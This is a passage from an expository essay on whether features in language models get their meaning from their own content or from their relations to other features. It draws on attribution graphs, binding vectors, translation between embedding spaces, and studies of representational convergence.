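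The positions of the days within the circle are harder to describe without relations. Gupta and colleagues took passages of web text that ended in the name of a day and replaced the name with each of the other six. Each passage gave seven points, one for each day, and the preceding words shifted all seven as a group. Across passages, points for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Subtracting the average of each passage's seven points reduced the scatter to 0.23. A day's position relative to the other days therefore varies much less than its position in the plane.

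A relationalist can take this as evidence that the relative position carries the content. But when a model reads an ordinary sentence, only one of the seven points is present, so later layers cannot compare it with the other six. An atomist can explain the result more simply by saying that the context adds one vector and the day adds another. If the spokes are separate features, the circle may even consist of seven small atoms instead of one large one.

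The pattern in the seasonal words is also consistent with both accounts. Karkada and colleagues explain it by a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often people write both "December" and "ski". An atomist can say that text carries information about the seasons, and that "December" gets its meaning from them and not from "ski".

The strongest reason to look beyond the circle is how the model uses it. When Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August, it treats August as 8, and the distances between months on the circle don't show that connection. If a feature's role helps determine its content, then a point on the circle represents August partly because later layers derive the number 8 from it, and the circle alone is not enough to explain the point's meaning.

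## A feature's role in a computation, from Dallas to Austin

The example of August suggests that a feature's role helps determine its content. If so, a relationalist needs a theory of how role helps determine content and a way to observe roles inside a model. Conceptual role semantics is one such theory. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how features activate one another, and their simplest example is about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

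### Versions of conceptual role semantics

The two best-known versions differ over how far a role extends. Gilbert Harman's is a one-factor theory, in which the role of the concept COW includes how seeing cows leads to thoughts about them and how those thoughts lead to actions, such as closing a gate. Because the role already includes these connections to cows, Harman needs no separate theory of reference.

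Ned Block's version has two factors. The first is the role a state has inside the head, which gives its *narrow meaning*. The second links the state to the things it refers to in the outside world, which determine its *wide meaning*. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) compares the thoughts "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block thinks them, both have the same wide meaning because they concern the same person. But only the first is sure to make him jump aside, since he might have forgotten his own name. Conversely, a teenager and an exact duplicate on a distant planet could both think "Michael Jackson struts" about two different performers. Their thoughts would have the same narrow meaning, but one could be true and the other false. On this theory, even a complete map of the causes inside a network would give only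 the narrow meaning of its features.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably already have some meaning in this sense. They disagree with Bender and Koller, who imagine an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people but could not pick out a coconut, because it has never come across anything the words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is only one part of a word's role, and an optional one. Roughly, people call something a postage stamp if someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A stamp could be made of glass or, for intelligent ants, of pheromones, so nobody learns the concept by surveying the things it refers to. Similarly, f = ma connects force, mass and acceleration, and most people who understand the equation can say little about what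 the three terms ultimately refer to.

These examples count against the idea that knowing a meaning is knowing a set of referents. They count less against Fodor's atomism, which requires only that stamps of any material cause the concept STAMP. Beliefs about letters and payment may well maintain that causal link without being part of what the concept means.

Piantadosi and Hill also argue that the text models learn from carries information about human conceptual roles because those roles generated it, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. On their view, determining which meanings a model has requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, since neither its training data nor its architecture can settle the question. Much of the evidence they cite from inside models concerns distances between those states, which do not show what a state does.

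Robert Brandom's *inferentialism* is a different theory of role, which grounds meaning in the norms of inference among speakers. Calling something a dog, for example, commits the speaker to its being an animal. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) think inferentialism suits language models better than the distributional theory does. Inferentialism explains meaning without relying on representations of an outside world, and it requires no view on whether models have minds. Arai and Tsugawa look for the norms partly in training on human ratings. They acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's commitments and the way models process language below the level of whole symbols.

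Brandom's theory has a more basic limit when applied to features. The roles it describes belong to public sentences, for which speakers can hold each other responsible, and a feature can't be held responsible in this way. Tracing causes inside a model may show that "Texas" leads to "Austin", but it can't show that "Texas" should lead to "Austin".

### Building an attribution graph

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which processes the information at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time, instead of rebuilding an activation vector. In their *cross-layer* version, each feature reads the residual stream at one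 layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

To study a prompt, they replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and add the corrections needed to match the original model's activations exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, at their values for that prompt. After this, and a similar treatment of some scaling factors, each feature's input is a simple sum. If feature s has activation aₛ, and wₛₜ is the total weight of the paths from s to a later feature t, then the link between them has strength

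Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

and the input to t is the sum of its incoming links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dallas" is active at 4 and "state" at 2, and that their weights to "Texas" are 0.5 and 0.25. The two links have strengths of 2 and 0.5, so "Texas" receives 2.5. If it needs at least 1 to become active, "Dallas" could activate it alone but "state" could not.

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Automatic pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand into *supernodes*, sets of features that have related meanings and play similar roles in the graph.

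### Replacing Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. The graph suggests that the model had partly memorized this answer and partly worked it out by way of Texas.

Features for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through a "say Austin" group. The "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" group directly.

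The graph describes a replacement for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the model itself by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model's top answers were then Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), so it still named state capitals, but of the wrong states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

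*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* then reports five swaps, in which the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group and activated features they had found with parallel prompts about other places.

| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
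| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

These results make the role of the "Texas" group in this computation fairly clear. It becomes active in response to a place in Texas and, in combination with "say a capital", produces "Austin". When the "California" group replaces it, the later features produce California's capital. Features for places that are not US states needed four times the strength to have a similar effect, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally.

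Atomists can also find support here. The "California" features came from a different prompt and were still about California after the move, as one would expect if they carried their content with them. But their effect depended on what else was active. They led to "Sacramento" because "say a capital" was also active, and presumably would not have done so in a sentence about the state's largest city.

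Another experiment in the same study shows that the similarity between features can't always tell us their roles. The model completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced its features for antonyms with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, it gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. The two sets of features thus have opposite functions, but the vectors the transcoder uses to read them all have positive dot products with one another, so the angles between those vectors don't reveal the opposition. The role of a feature for oppositeness is also easy to describe, whereas it is hard to say what in the environment would cause such a feature.

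A role in the philosophers' sense covers everything an internal state can lead to, but each graph covers only one prompt. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas. In the Dallas prompt, law is irrelevant and the feature just helps to represent Texas, but law could matter a great deal in other prompts. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the graphs "execution traces" and contrast them with general algorithms. They found both the two-step route and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B as well.

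### Triggers and effects

A label based on the passages that activate a feature leaves out the feature's effects. For example, one feature in the "say Austin" group responds to various landmarks in central Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues assigned it to that group because it promotes the word "Austin".

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, systematically compared what activates a feature with how the feature affects the model's output. One of their features is most active on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. These two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in settings without any fighting, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

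The researchers had a language model write three descriptions of each feature. The first was based on the passages that most activated the feature, the second on the words that became more likely when the researchers amplified it, and the third on the words that its direction would promote if the model's output layer were applied to it directly.

They then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge model read three texts, one written with the feature amplified and two written with random features amplified, and had to choose the one that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

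For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on triggers passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the two kinds based on effects. For dictionary elements from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, descriptions based on triggers passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 56% for the two kinds based on effects. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The descriptions based on effects were often more abstract versions of those based on triggers.

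The war feature is awkward for the view that only causes outside the network fix a feature's content. On that view, the feature means business rivalry, even though it also promotes words about war. Conceptual role semantics gives a more natural description because it counts both what triggers the feature and what the feature promotes. But a trigger and an effect can both lie outside the network, so an atomist who counts outside effects as well as outside causes can give the same description.

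### Defining several nodes at once

Definition by role looks circular because "Texas" is defined as the group that leads to "say Austin", which is itself defined as the group that "Texas" leads to. David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, avoided this circle by defining all the terms together. His method is to write down all of a theory's claims about them, replace each name with a variable, and define each item as whatever fits in place of its variable.

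Applied to a simplified version of the Dallas graph, the method gives one long sentence. There are x, y and z such that:

- the word "Dallas" activates x
- the word "capital" activates y
- x and y together activate z
- z raises the probability of the word "Austin"

The "Texas" group is whatever takes the place of x. This definition is not circular, because it does not mention Texas, but it does mention three words whose identity the method assumes. It is too short, since a feature for large southern cities might also fit. A better definition would include links from many other prompts.

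Without such words the method can fail. Suppose a network has features for hot and cold that affect two later features as follows.

| | Effect on "say hot" | Effect on "say cold" |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | +1 | −1 |
| "cold" | −1 | +1 |

With variables in place of names, the theory is that a raises c and lowers d, while b raises d and lowers c. This is true if a is "hot", b is "cold", c is "say hot" and d is "say cold", but it is also true if "hot" is swapped with "cold" and "say hot" with "say cold". Because the links are symmetric, they cannot determine which feature is "hot". Adding a feature for fire that activates "hot" and one for ice that activates "cold" doesn't help, because those two can be swapped as well. Distances had the same problem in the colour networks and the circle of days.

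A single link to something outside the network is enough to identify all four features. If c raises the probability of the printed word "hot", then c must be "say hot", and the identities of the other three follow. A relationalist can therefore hold that relations among features mostly determine their meanings, but that at least one feature must also be linked to something outside the network. It is a further question whether a link to a printed word is enough for models trained only on text.

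Exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks, because link strengths will differ slightly. If one +1 were really +0.97, we could tell the four features apart without an anchor. But a difference that identifies a feature need not explain what the feature means. It would be very strange if a feature meant "hot" because one of its links was 3% weaker than another.

### Vectors that show what goes with what

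Some vectors seem to have no content beyond their role. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, it has to represent that Bob goes with Thailand. A list of active features for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand would not include that pairing. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) makes the same point with the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, which contain the same numbers in a different order. Wattenberg and Viégas argued in a 2024 survey that a list of a network's features is incomplete without an account of how the network combines them into relationships.

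Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models solve this problem by adding a *binding vector* to the activation vector for each item. Names receive vectors from one set (b₀, b₁) and countries from another (c₀, c₁):

- Alice + b₀ and France + c₀
- Bob + b₁ and Thailand + c₁

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding vector matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₁ − c₀ by averaging over many texts. Adding it to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand swaps the two countries' binding vectors. They did the same for the names and measured accuracy in a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters.

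| Binding vectors exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

When the binding vectors are exchanged on one side, the model treats Alice as living in Bangkok. Exchanging them on both sides makes the vectors match again and restores the correct answers. Using random vectors instead of the estimated differences had almost no effect. The double exchange is a mirror-image swap carried out in a working model, and it shows that only the match between binding vectors matters for this task.

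The model assigns binding vectors in order of mention, but that order does not explain how it uses them, so b₁ need not mean "second". After the double exchange, Alice has b₁ and the model still answers correctly. Feng and Steinhardt also altered the position information so that the two names gradually moved past each other in the text, and this changed very little.

An atomist may reply that binding vectors, like the subscripts in x₁ and x₂, help to arrange meanings but have none themselves. This reply is reasonable, and it limits what the case can support. Even if a binding vector is nothing but its role, a feature for Texas may be more than that. Models also do not always use binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt found them in every sufficiently large model from two families, but one model used a different mechanism for a question-answering task.

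Adding binding vectors works because each word has its own activation vector. If a model had to store the whole text in one vector, addition would lose the pairing, since

(France + c₀) + (Thailand + c₁) = (France + c₁) + (Thailand + c₀)

Zhang and McCoy instead multiply the vector for each item by a vector for its position, as the tensor product probe did for Othello. They fitted this formula to the vectors that three language models produce at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for more than 60% of the variance in each model's vectors.

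### Do roles presuppose units?

The main objection to basing meaning on attribution graphs is that their nodes are dictionary features. A role consists of links between nodes, so someone has to choose the nodes first, and dictionaries vary a good deal with size and training run. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and features tended to become less general as the transcoder grew.

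A relationalist can reply that the "Texas" node was always a group of features. Its members concern different aspects of Texas, and the researchers grouped them because they play the same role in this graph. On this view, roles determine which features count as one unit, so it does not matter whether a dictionary divides Texas into four features or forty. The Ramsey–Lewis definition likewise does not specify how many features x contains. The swaps support this reply because they changed the original model's answers, and the researchers had chosen their labels and groups before they saw the results.

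This is convincing for a coarse role like that of "Texas", but it does not fully answer the objection. Features have the same role if they have similar links to other nodes, and those nodes also come from the dictionary. Lewis's method can define many items at once only if a set of candidates to fill the places already exists. Lindsey and colleagues also admit that grouping features by hand is subjective. A good test would be to trace the Dallas prompt in one model with several independently trained transcoders and see whether the same groups and links recur. The result from Gemma 2 is encouraging, but it comes from a different model.

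The links are also uncertain, because a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations without computing them the way the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The same effect could make the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" look more important than it is. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

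Transcoders can also break up geometric structure. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found evidence that models add using a helix-like representation of numbers. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits, so an analyst who relied on the graphs would probably assign roles to the wrong units.

The graphs also leave out parts of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The corrections that make the replacement match the model appear as *error nodes*, whose causes nobody can trace. In one malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has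 features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them.

For a theory of role, the method's most serious gap is its treatment of attention. It freezes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, of which 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. One possible explanation they mention is that binding vectors connect "B" with "1945". If so, the graph omits vectors that contribute only through their role.

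## Translating between embedding models without paired examples

In the network for "hot" and "cold", the features could be swapped because their links were symmetric. Large systems are rarely this symmetric, so the relations among their items might be enough to match the items of one system to those of another. One way to test this is with embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors.

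### Matching two systems from the inside

Psychologists had already studied the problem for concepts. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) contrasts an "external grounding" theory, in which a concept's meaning depends on its connection to the world, with a "conceptual web" account, in which it depends on relations to other concepts in the same system. These are the outward and inward relations of the philosophical debate. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, looks for matching concepts in two systems, such as two people or two theories, using only the similarities within each system. In simulations, Goldstone and Rogosky found that these similarities were sufficient, but that adding external information helped. *Making Comparisons*, a page from Goldstone's laboratory at Indiana University, therefore treats the two accounts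 as mutually reinforcing rather than competing.

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, argue that each concept has a unique signature within its system, and that learning becomes easier as the number of concepts grows. (*Aligning to learn*, a talk at the ICLR conference, suggested that children match systems in this way when they learn labels for objects.)

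Adding a fifth colour to the earlier example shows why having more points helps. Network A placed red at (0, 0), yellow at (3, 0), green at (3, 4) and blue at (0, 4), so swapping red with yellow and green with blue left every distance unchanged. A purple point at (−1, 1) is 1.4 from red, 3.2 from blue, 4.1 from yellow and 5 from green, so the same swap would change purple's distances. Each colour now has a different set of distances to the others, and anyone with a labelled copy of the five points could use those distances to label an unlabelled copy.

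Two real systems never match exactly, and the number of ways to pair their items grows from 120 for five items each to more than two quintillion for twenty. So even if internal relations determine the right match, we may not be able to find it.

### Two million passages and no pairs

An embedding model maps passages with similar meanings to nearby vectors, which makes it useful for search. But each model has its own space, so when two unrelated models embed the same passage, the cosine between their vectors is usually close to zero.

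In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to translate between two models' embedding spaces without knowing any passage's vector in both. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million vectors from each model. All the passages came from one collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, but no passage appeared in both sets.

A network A₁ carries a vector x from the first model into a shared latent space, which neither model uses itself. A network T processes it there, and a network B₂ carries the result into the second model's space:

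F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

F₂ makes the opposite journey with A₂, T and B₁.

Without pairs, training relies on indirect signs of a good translation. Separate networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify, which makes the two distributions match. Other networks are used similarly in the shared space, where they learn to identify which model a vector came from. A penalty, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², measures how much a vector changes when it is translated to the other space and back. Another penalty is meant to keep the dot products between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space.

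A wrong translation can satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose two models each arrange the same four colours in network A's rectangle, centred on the origin, and a translator swaps red with yellow and green with blue. Each translated point coincides with a real one, translating back restores the original, and every dot product stays the same. Vec2vec can therefore succeed only if the spaces are irregular enough to rule out such swaps, which makes it a good test of whether two systems can be matched by their internal relations.

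### How good the translations are

To score a translation, Jha and colleagues embedded 65,536 passages with both models and divided them into batches of 8,192. They counted how often a translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. On the familiar kind of text, this happened 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. Here are six of the twenty translations they tested between five text models.

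| Translation | Backbones | Familiar text, no translation | Familiar text, vec2vec | Medical records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | both BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | both BERT | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Granite to GTR | RoBERTa, T5 | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | BERT, T5 | 0% | 91% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | T5, BERT | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | BERT, T5 | 0% | 82% | 1% |

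Three of the five models were built from the same pretrained network, or *backbone*, called BERT. Their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation, presumably because they inherited the same orientation from BERT. The six translations between these models are therefore almost no evidence about internal relations. The other fourteen are much better evidence, because the vectors matched no more often than chance before translation and at least 82% of the time after it.

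The task is difficult even for an algorithm that has both models' vectors for the same passages and only has to pair them up. Jha and colleagues also tested standard matching algorithms this way on batches of passages, and the algorithms got almost none of the pairs right when the models had different backbones.

Jha and colleagues describe accuracy on medical records as high, but between different backbones it ranged from 1% to 60%. From GTE to E5, 98% of the vectors already matched before translation, and translating them made the match worse. Part of the failure is probably due to crowding, because medical records are so alike in E5's space that an algorithm with no correct matches still produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.93 to the right answers. Vec2vec's translations from GTR averaged 0.82, which is too imprecise to tell such similar records apart. They were still better than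 chance, ranking the right record about 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th for guessing.

Vec2vec also did poorly with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Between 0% and 35% of vectors matched when translated into CLIP's space, and between 0% and 72% when translated out of it. The shared structure seems to depend a good deal on the models being trained on similar data in similar ways.

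The published figures come from the best of several training runs. In a separate check with limited training time, fourteen of fifteen runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of models with the same backbone, but only three of fifteen did for a pair with different backbones. Choosing the best run by accuracy would require some paired passages, which the method is supposed to work without.

In translation from GTE to GTR, removing the penalty on return trips, the penalty on pairwise relations or the comparison in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%. All three may be necessary, but one failed run without a component would not be enough to establish this, because the complete method often fails too.

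A method given no information about individual passages found the right match among thousands accurately enough that someone with a stolen database of vectors could learn what the texts were about.

### A linear map is enough

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) obtained similar results with a much simpler method. It subtracts the average from each set of vectors, scales every vector to length 1, sorts each set into 20 clusters, and measures the cosines between the clusters' centres. It then pairs the centres in one space with those in the other so that the two tables of cosines agree as closely as possible. This is the five-colour puzzle with more points, and the method uses only information about relations within each space.

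The method describes each passage by its cosine similarities to the paired centres, and repeats the clustering 30 times to make these descriptions more reliable. It tentatively matches each passage with the average of the 50 passages in the other space that have the most similar descriptions. It then uses these rough matches to calculate the rotation that best maps one space onto the other. It uses that rotation to find better matches, recalculates the rotation from them, and repeats the process.

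Dar tested twelve translations among four of the same models, and the right passage was nearest 96% to 100% of the time. For E5 and GTR, vec2vec's hardest pair, accuracy rose from 82% to 96% in one direction and from 84% to 98% in the other. Results barely changed across three runs. Each run used about 26,000 passages per model instead of a million and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. But Dar tested only familiar text, so it is unclear whether the simpler method would do any better on medical records.

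The final map W is an average of rotations, so it is linear. If a vector is a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, then

W(Σ zᵢdᵢ) = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ)

A linear map translates a weighted sum of directions into the sum of the translated directions, with the same strengths. This suits an atomist, who could translate a list of labelled directions from one model to another, one entry at a time. A nonlinear map could turn one direction into different directions at different points, and the list would then be no use in the second model.

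The result fits the relational account equally well. An exact rotation preserves both the directions and the relations between them, as it did for the word vectors, and the method found the map by comparing relations. The success of a linear map therefore does not favor either account.

So far, the atomist's half of this follows from the algebra, not from an experiment. Dar translated vectors for whole passages and did not check whether a direction that tracks salt in one model still tracks it in another after translation.

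The translations were also far from exact. Their average cosines with the right answers were between 0.49 and 0.65, or angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. (Centring lowers these figures by removing a large component that all the vectors in a space share.) The right passage was still nearly always the nearest, since unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The models' embeddings therefore match much better in which passages are close together than in exactly where each passage lies.

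### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as support for a strong form of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The original hypothesis is that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. In the strong form, one can also learn to translate between networks' representations without paired examples, if the networks share a training objective and a type of input.

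Vec2vec shows that some existing models have similar embedding spaces, but not that models are becoming more similar. The evidence for that trend comes from comparing vision models with language models. Researchers give images to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measure how similarly the two models arrange the same items. Unlike vec2vec, these comparisons use known pairs. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

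Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why similarity scores can rise with a model's size even when the models have nothing in common. One is width. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a popular score, compares two tables of dot products between items. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so any such table has large entries on its diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Two such tables look alike whatever the vectors represent. In simulations with random vectors, CKA scores approached 0.8, while RSA, the method based on correlating distances, did not have this problem.

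The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the highest score.

### Calibrating by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring what chance alone would produce. They shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions, and calculate the score again. They repeat this several hundred times, searching for the best pair of layers after each shuffle, so the chance scores benefit from the search as much as the real one does. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

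max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.125, and a large one scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30. The large model's raw score is almost 50% higher, but the calibrated score is 0.20 for both.

They applied this method to 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Besides CKA, they used a shared-neighbour score, the proportion of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. The score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

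| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, scores that compare the models' whole arrangements no longer clearly increased with ability, while the trend for scores that compare neighbours hardly changed. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, on which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

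They also report that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the neighbours are. The evidence that models disagree about distances is weaker. They used a version of CKA that counts only extremely close items, and its scores were near 1 before calibration, which suggests that the tables contained little apart from each item's similarity to itself. The test may therefore have been unable to detect agreement about distances.

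### Which items are related, and how closely

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison between CKA and shared neighbours changes two things at once, either of which could explain the results. CKA is global and depends on numerical values, while the neighbour score is local and does not.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. Their score is the proportion of links that two models' trees share. In the five-colour example, the tree links purple with red and blue, red with yellow, and blue with green. Doubling every point's first coordinate changes eight of the ten distances, but three of the four links remain.

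In each of the same 204 pairs, the trees shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size. You and colleagues conclude that the pattern of relations among items converges globally as well as locally.

However, much of the tree reflects local structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. In the five-colour example, they are three of the four links, and only the link between purple and blue joins one group to another. The rank correlation of 0.97 between tree overlap and shared neighbours across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising. A stricter test would count only links between items that are not among each other's ten nearest neighbours.

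You and colleagues then tested how much agreement remains when distances matter. They gave each shared link a weight

w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ)

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ is stricter. The second column below shows how much a link counts if its two lengths differ by 10%, and the others show how much of the original calibrated agreement remained.

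| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement had to fall, because making the weights stricter can only reduce them. At τ = 0.01, a 10% difference counts as almost complete disagreement, and it is hard to see why a theory of meaning would require such precision. It would be more informative to test whether agreement about distances increases with model size, as agreement about neighbours does.

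For language models, the trend weakened considerably when lengths were counted. Within families of models, the average rank correlation between size and the neighbour score was 0.91 with lengths ignored, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.38 at τ = 0.1. For the tree, the correlations were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.39. The correlation between the size of the vision model and the neighbour score fell only from 0.76 to 0.71 at τ = 0.1. Distances therefore seem to converge less than neighbourhoods do, though they may still converge to some extent.

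Both groups found a similar pattern when they compared video with text. But the second study is not an independent replication of the first, because the main results of both come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia items and largely the same models. Those models are also far behind today's.

### Relations that a relational account can use

An account of shared meaning based on which items are close to each other fits the results much better than one that requires exact distances to match. If exact distances had to match, vision and language models would share almost no meaning. There was already a reason not to require this, since a network can stretch one layer and compensate in the next without changing what it does.

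The cosines between word vectors barely changed between runs because those runs applied one method to one text, though near-ties still reshuffled the lists of neighbours. Distances differ much more across different kinds of models. Comparisons with a clear margin should hold despite both kinds of change. For example, a relational account can rely on "ferry" being closer to "boat" than to "salary", but not on "boat" being exactly its third-nearest neighbour or on their cosine being exactly 0.58.

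The studies of translation and convergence compared stored vectors but did not test how later computations use them, so they support a relational account based on similarity more than one based on role. Similar vectors can play different roles, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the features for synonyms and antonyms pointed in similar directions but had opposite effects.

An atomist can also explain why the spaces match. Ferries and boats are similar things, so any model that tracks what passages are about will tend to place passages about them close together. Roads and Love, who think that meaning resides in relationships, describe each conceptual system as "a window on a shared reality". If the systems match because they reflect the same reality, their internal relations could be good evidence of what their items mean without giving them that meaning.

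The relationalist gains an answer to the problem of swapped labels. In the small examples, relations could not determine which item was which, but with thousands of passages they usually can, at least for familiar text. However, translation only transfers labels from one model to another. As with the colour networks, the first labels still have to come from outside, from someone who knows which texts produced which vectors.

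## Colour words in models trained only on text

A relationalist might hope to find the first labels for a model's features by matching the relations among them to relations in the world. Colour is a good test case because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people, and a model trained only on text has never received an image.

### Colour terms and perceptual space

CIELAB is a colour space with three coordinates, for lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the positions of colour names in CIELAB with their representations in BERT and two other language models of that generation. They took the CIELAB positions from a survey in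 which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples, placing each of the 18 most common names at the average position of the samples given that name. To represent each name in the models, they put it into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaged the activation vectors.

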